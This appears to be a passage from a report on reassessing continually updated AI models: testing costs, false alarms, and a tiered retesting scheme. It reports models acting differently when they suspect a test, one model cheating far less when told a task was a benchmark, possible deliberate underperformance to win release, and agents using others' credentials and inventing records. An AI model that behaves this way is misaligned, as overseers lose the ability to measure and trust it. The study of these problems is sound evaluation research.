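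Henry tested ISOPRO, a fine-tuning system built on these principles, on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The two tasks were scheduling jobs and writing short Python functions, and software checked every answer. ISOPRO raised scores by an average of 9 points across the six combinations of model and task, with results ranging from a gain of 25.6 points to a loss of 5.6.

In the result most relevant to reassessment, a model trained with a rival method scored 13.3% on scheduling before training, 23.3% after the first round, and 13.3% again after the sixth. Testing only before the first round and after the sixth would have shown no change. But there were only 30 problems, so the scores differ by just three correct answers (four versus seven), and Henry ran most combinations only once.

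ISOPRO separates stable from learning parts by freezing the original weights and training only a LoRA addition, yet one model's score at one level of scheduling problem fell from 66.7% to zero. Freezing the weights did not protect the ability while the addition was active, although removing the addition should restore it. However, the reported figures are hard to reconcile. Henry describes the model's original score as near zero at the other five levels, which would give an average of about 11% across all six, but reports an average of 41.7%.

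The experiments give some reason to test during training, but they do not involve dangerous capabilities, a released product or a frontier model. Henry also acknowledges that no automatic check exists for judgments about safety.

### Cost and the shortage of testers

Outside testers already struggle to assess models once. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days instead of weeks, often through a single API connection with usage limits that they share with other testers. Harder tests also cost more to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked for a benchmark of serious, unpublished software flaws. Such flaws sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, so 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began.

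A simple model shows how cost should affect the interval. Let *K* be the cost of a full assessment, *λ* the number of dangerous changes expected per month, and *H* the expected harm for each month that such a change goes unseen. If every assessment finds the problem, the total monthly cost is

*K*/*P* + *λHP*/2,

which is lowest when

*P* = √(2*K*/(*λH*)).

With invented values of *K* = $2 million, *λ* = 0.02 and *H* = $50 million, the best interval is two months. If assessments cost a quarter as much, it would be one month. Nobody knows *λ* or *H* for a real model, so the formula cannot determine the right interval in practice. But it shows that the cost of testing is a reason to make tests cheaper and narrower, and a reason to test less often only when the danger is small.

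Besides money, access is a constraint. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with companies because they grant access voluntarily, and he attributes the short testing periods and limited connections to this dependence. Repeated assessments would increase that dependence unless testers had a lasting right of access.

### Models that learn from the tests

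A model that keeps learning in use may learn to pass its tests, as the Initiative warns. A developer can largely prevent this by testing a frozen copy and keeping the test transcripts out of all later training data.

Selecting checkpoints that happen to pass a test is harder to avoid. Suppose a test catches a certain flaw 95% of the time, and the developer responds to each failure by training another checkpoint with the same flaw. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one flawed checkpoint has passed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The developer has then selected a checkpoint that passes the test, even though the model learned nothing from it. Testers can guard against this by keeping some tasks secret, replacing them regularly and asking how many checkpoints failed before one passed.

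### Models that recognise the tests

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real cases. All six did worse in the tests, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their written reasoning, the models described the situation as a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones.

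Results depended on the purpose that a model attributed to the test. Models that correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. The rate fell to 22.8% when they misidentified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they treated the warning itself as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment in which telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved its results strongly in opposite directions. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

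The bias can also run the other way. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post that its author calls very tentative, describes a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour changed the cheating rates.

| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

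A tester who always included the line would report that cheating fell by 46 points between the two versions, but without the line it fell by 23. Half of the apparent improvement would come from the newer model's reaction to the line, and anyone who compares scores over time could mistake a similar reaction for improvement. The result comes from one artificial task, and Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the line.

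Capability tests have a similar weakness. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers think. A model that recognises a test and is able to deceive could underperform to improve its chances of release.

One reply is to make the tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, published by OpenAI in June 2026, describes having a new model continue real conversations with identifying details removed. For agents, a second model imitates their tools' responses. A developer could replay the same conversations with every new checkpoint. But OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* that inconsistencies in the imitated responses can still reveal to a model that it is being tested, and that newer models spot them more easily.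 OpenAI also says that outside testers generally cannot get such data, because the conversations are private. Ordinary conversations would also rarely reveal whether a model could help build a weapon.

OpenAI looks for rare failures by giving auditor agents a lot of computing power and having them change the task after each attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. Fixed tests are less reliable for estimating how often a model misbehaves, but they are still useful for comparing models, since those that did better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use.

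### False alarms

The more tests a developer runs, the more often one will fail by chance. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

At that rate, about 562 of 876 harmless checkpoints would trigger an alarm, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

Repeating a failed test with new attempts solves most of the problem. The numbers in the next table hold if each run detects a real change 80% of the time and errors in different runs are independent.

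| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms in 876 checkpoints | Chance of catching a real change at one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| One failed run | 562 | 80% |
| Two failed runs in a row | 43 | 64% |
| Three failed runs in a row | 2 | 51% |

The stricter rule, which requires three runs, misses more changes at any one checkpoint, but a lasting change can still be caught when the same tests are repeated five hours later. The chance of catching it within four checkpoints would be about 94% if errors were independent, but real errors are only partly independent. Repeating the tests will not help if they do not cover a capability or the model recognises them.

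### A tiered scheme

Robotics researchers have proposed scaling each reassessment to the size of the change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends targeted tests after minor updates and a renewed evaluation after changes to a robot's core behaviour or physical abilities, rather than full recertification after every observation. A similar scheme for a released AI model could have three levels.

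| Level | When it starts | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check | Every new checkpoint, system prompt, tool or default token budget | Record the change and run automated tests of dangerous capabilities and refusals |
| Targeted test, lasting days | Three failed runs in a row; a major new tool; a tenfold larger token budget; a strong new public scaffold | Test the affected capability with the best current scaffold and several budgets |
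| Full assessment, lasting weeks | Total change above a set limit; a serious incident; a much better test method; a latest date | Repeat the whole risk assessment, including expert and long-running tests |

The quick check needs two frozen versions of each checkpoint: a helpful-only version to test capabilities and the public version to test refusals. Testers should compare both with the last fully assessed version.

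Suppose CodeBot gets a new checkpoint every five hours and each makes it 0.1% more capable. If the limit is 20% growth, CodeBot reaches it after about 182 updates, or 38 days. A two-week full assessment started at that point would finish about 67 checkpoints later, when CodeBot would be about 28% more capable than the last fully assessed version. The developer would have to pause updates during the assessment or choose a limit that leaves room for this growth.

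A deadline for reassessment matters most for a product that its developer never changes. Without a change by the developer, nothing triggers the quick checks, although customers may be adding better scaffolds every month. The developer could set the deadline according to how long it expects the safety margin to last, and bring it forward if capability grows faster than expected.

The evidence for these levels is uneven. Cursor has shown that automated tests can fit into a five-hour cycle, but it has not shown this for tests of dangerous new abilities. Results from AISI and ARC Prize strongly support retesting after a large change in token budget or scaffold. The incidents of 2026 support reassessment when new evidence appears. The 20% limit and the three-run rule are illustrations, and no published data show which values would work.

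The largest gap is that the scheme depends on quick checks to decide when slower tests are needed, but the Frontier Model Forum does not yet consider such checks reliable. A developer could measure how well its own checks work by secretly fine-tuning copies of a model to add known dangerous skills and counting how many copies the checks flag. Even if the checks flagged all of 30 copies, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, and skills that a model picks up gradually from its users might be harder to detect than skills that researchers add on purpose.
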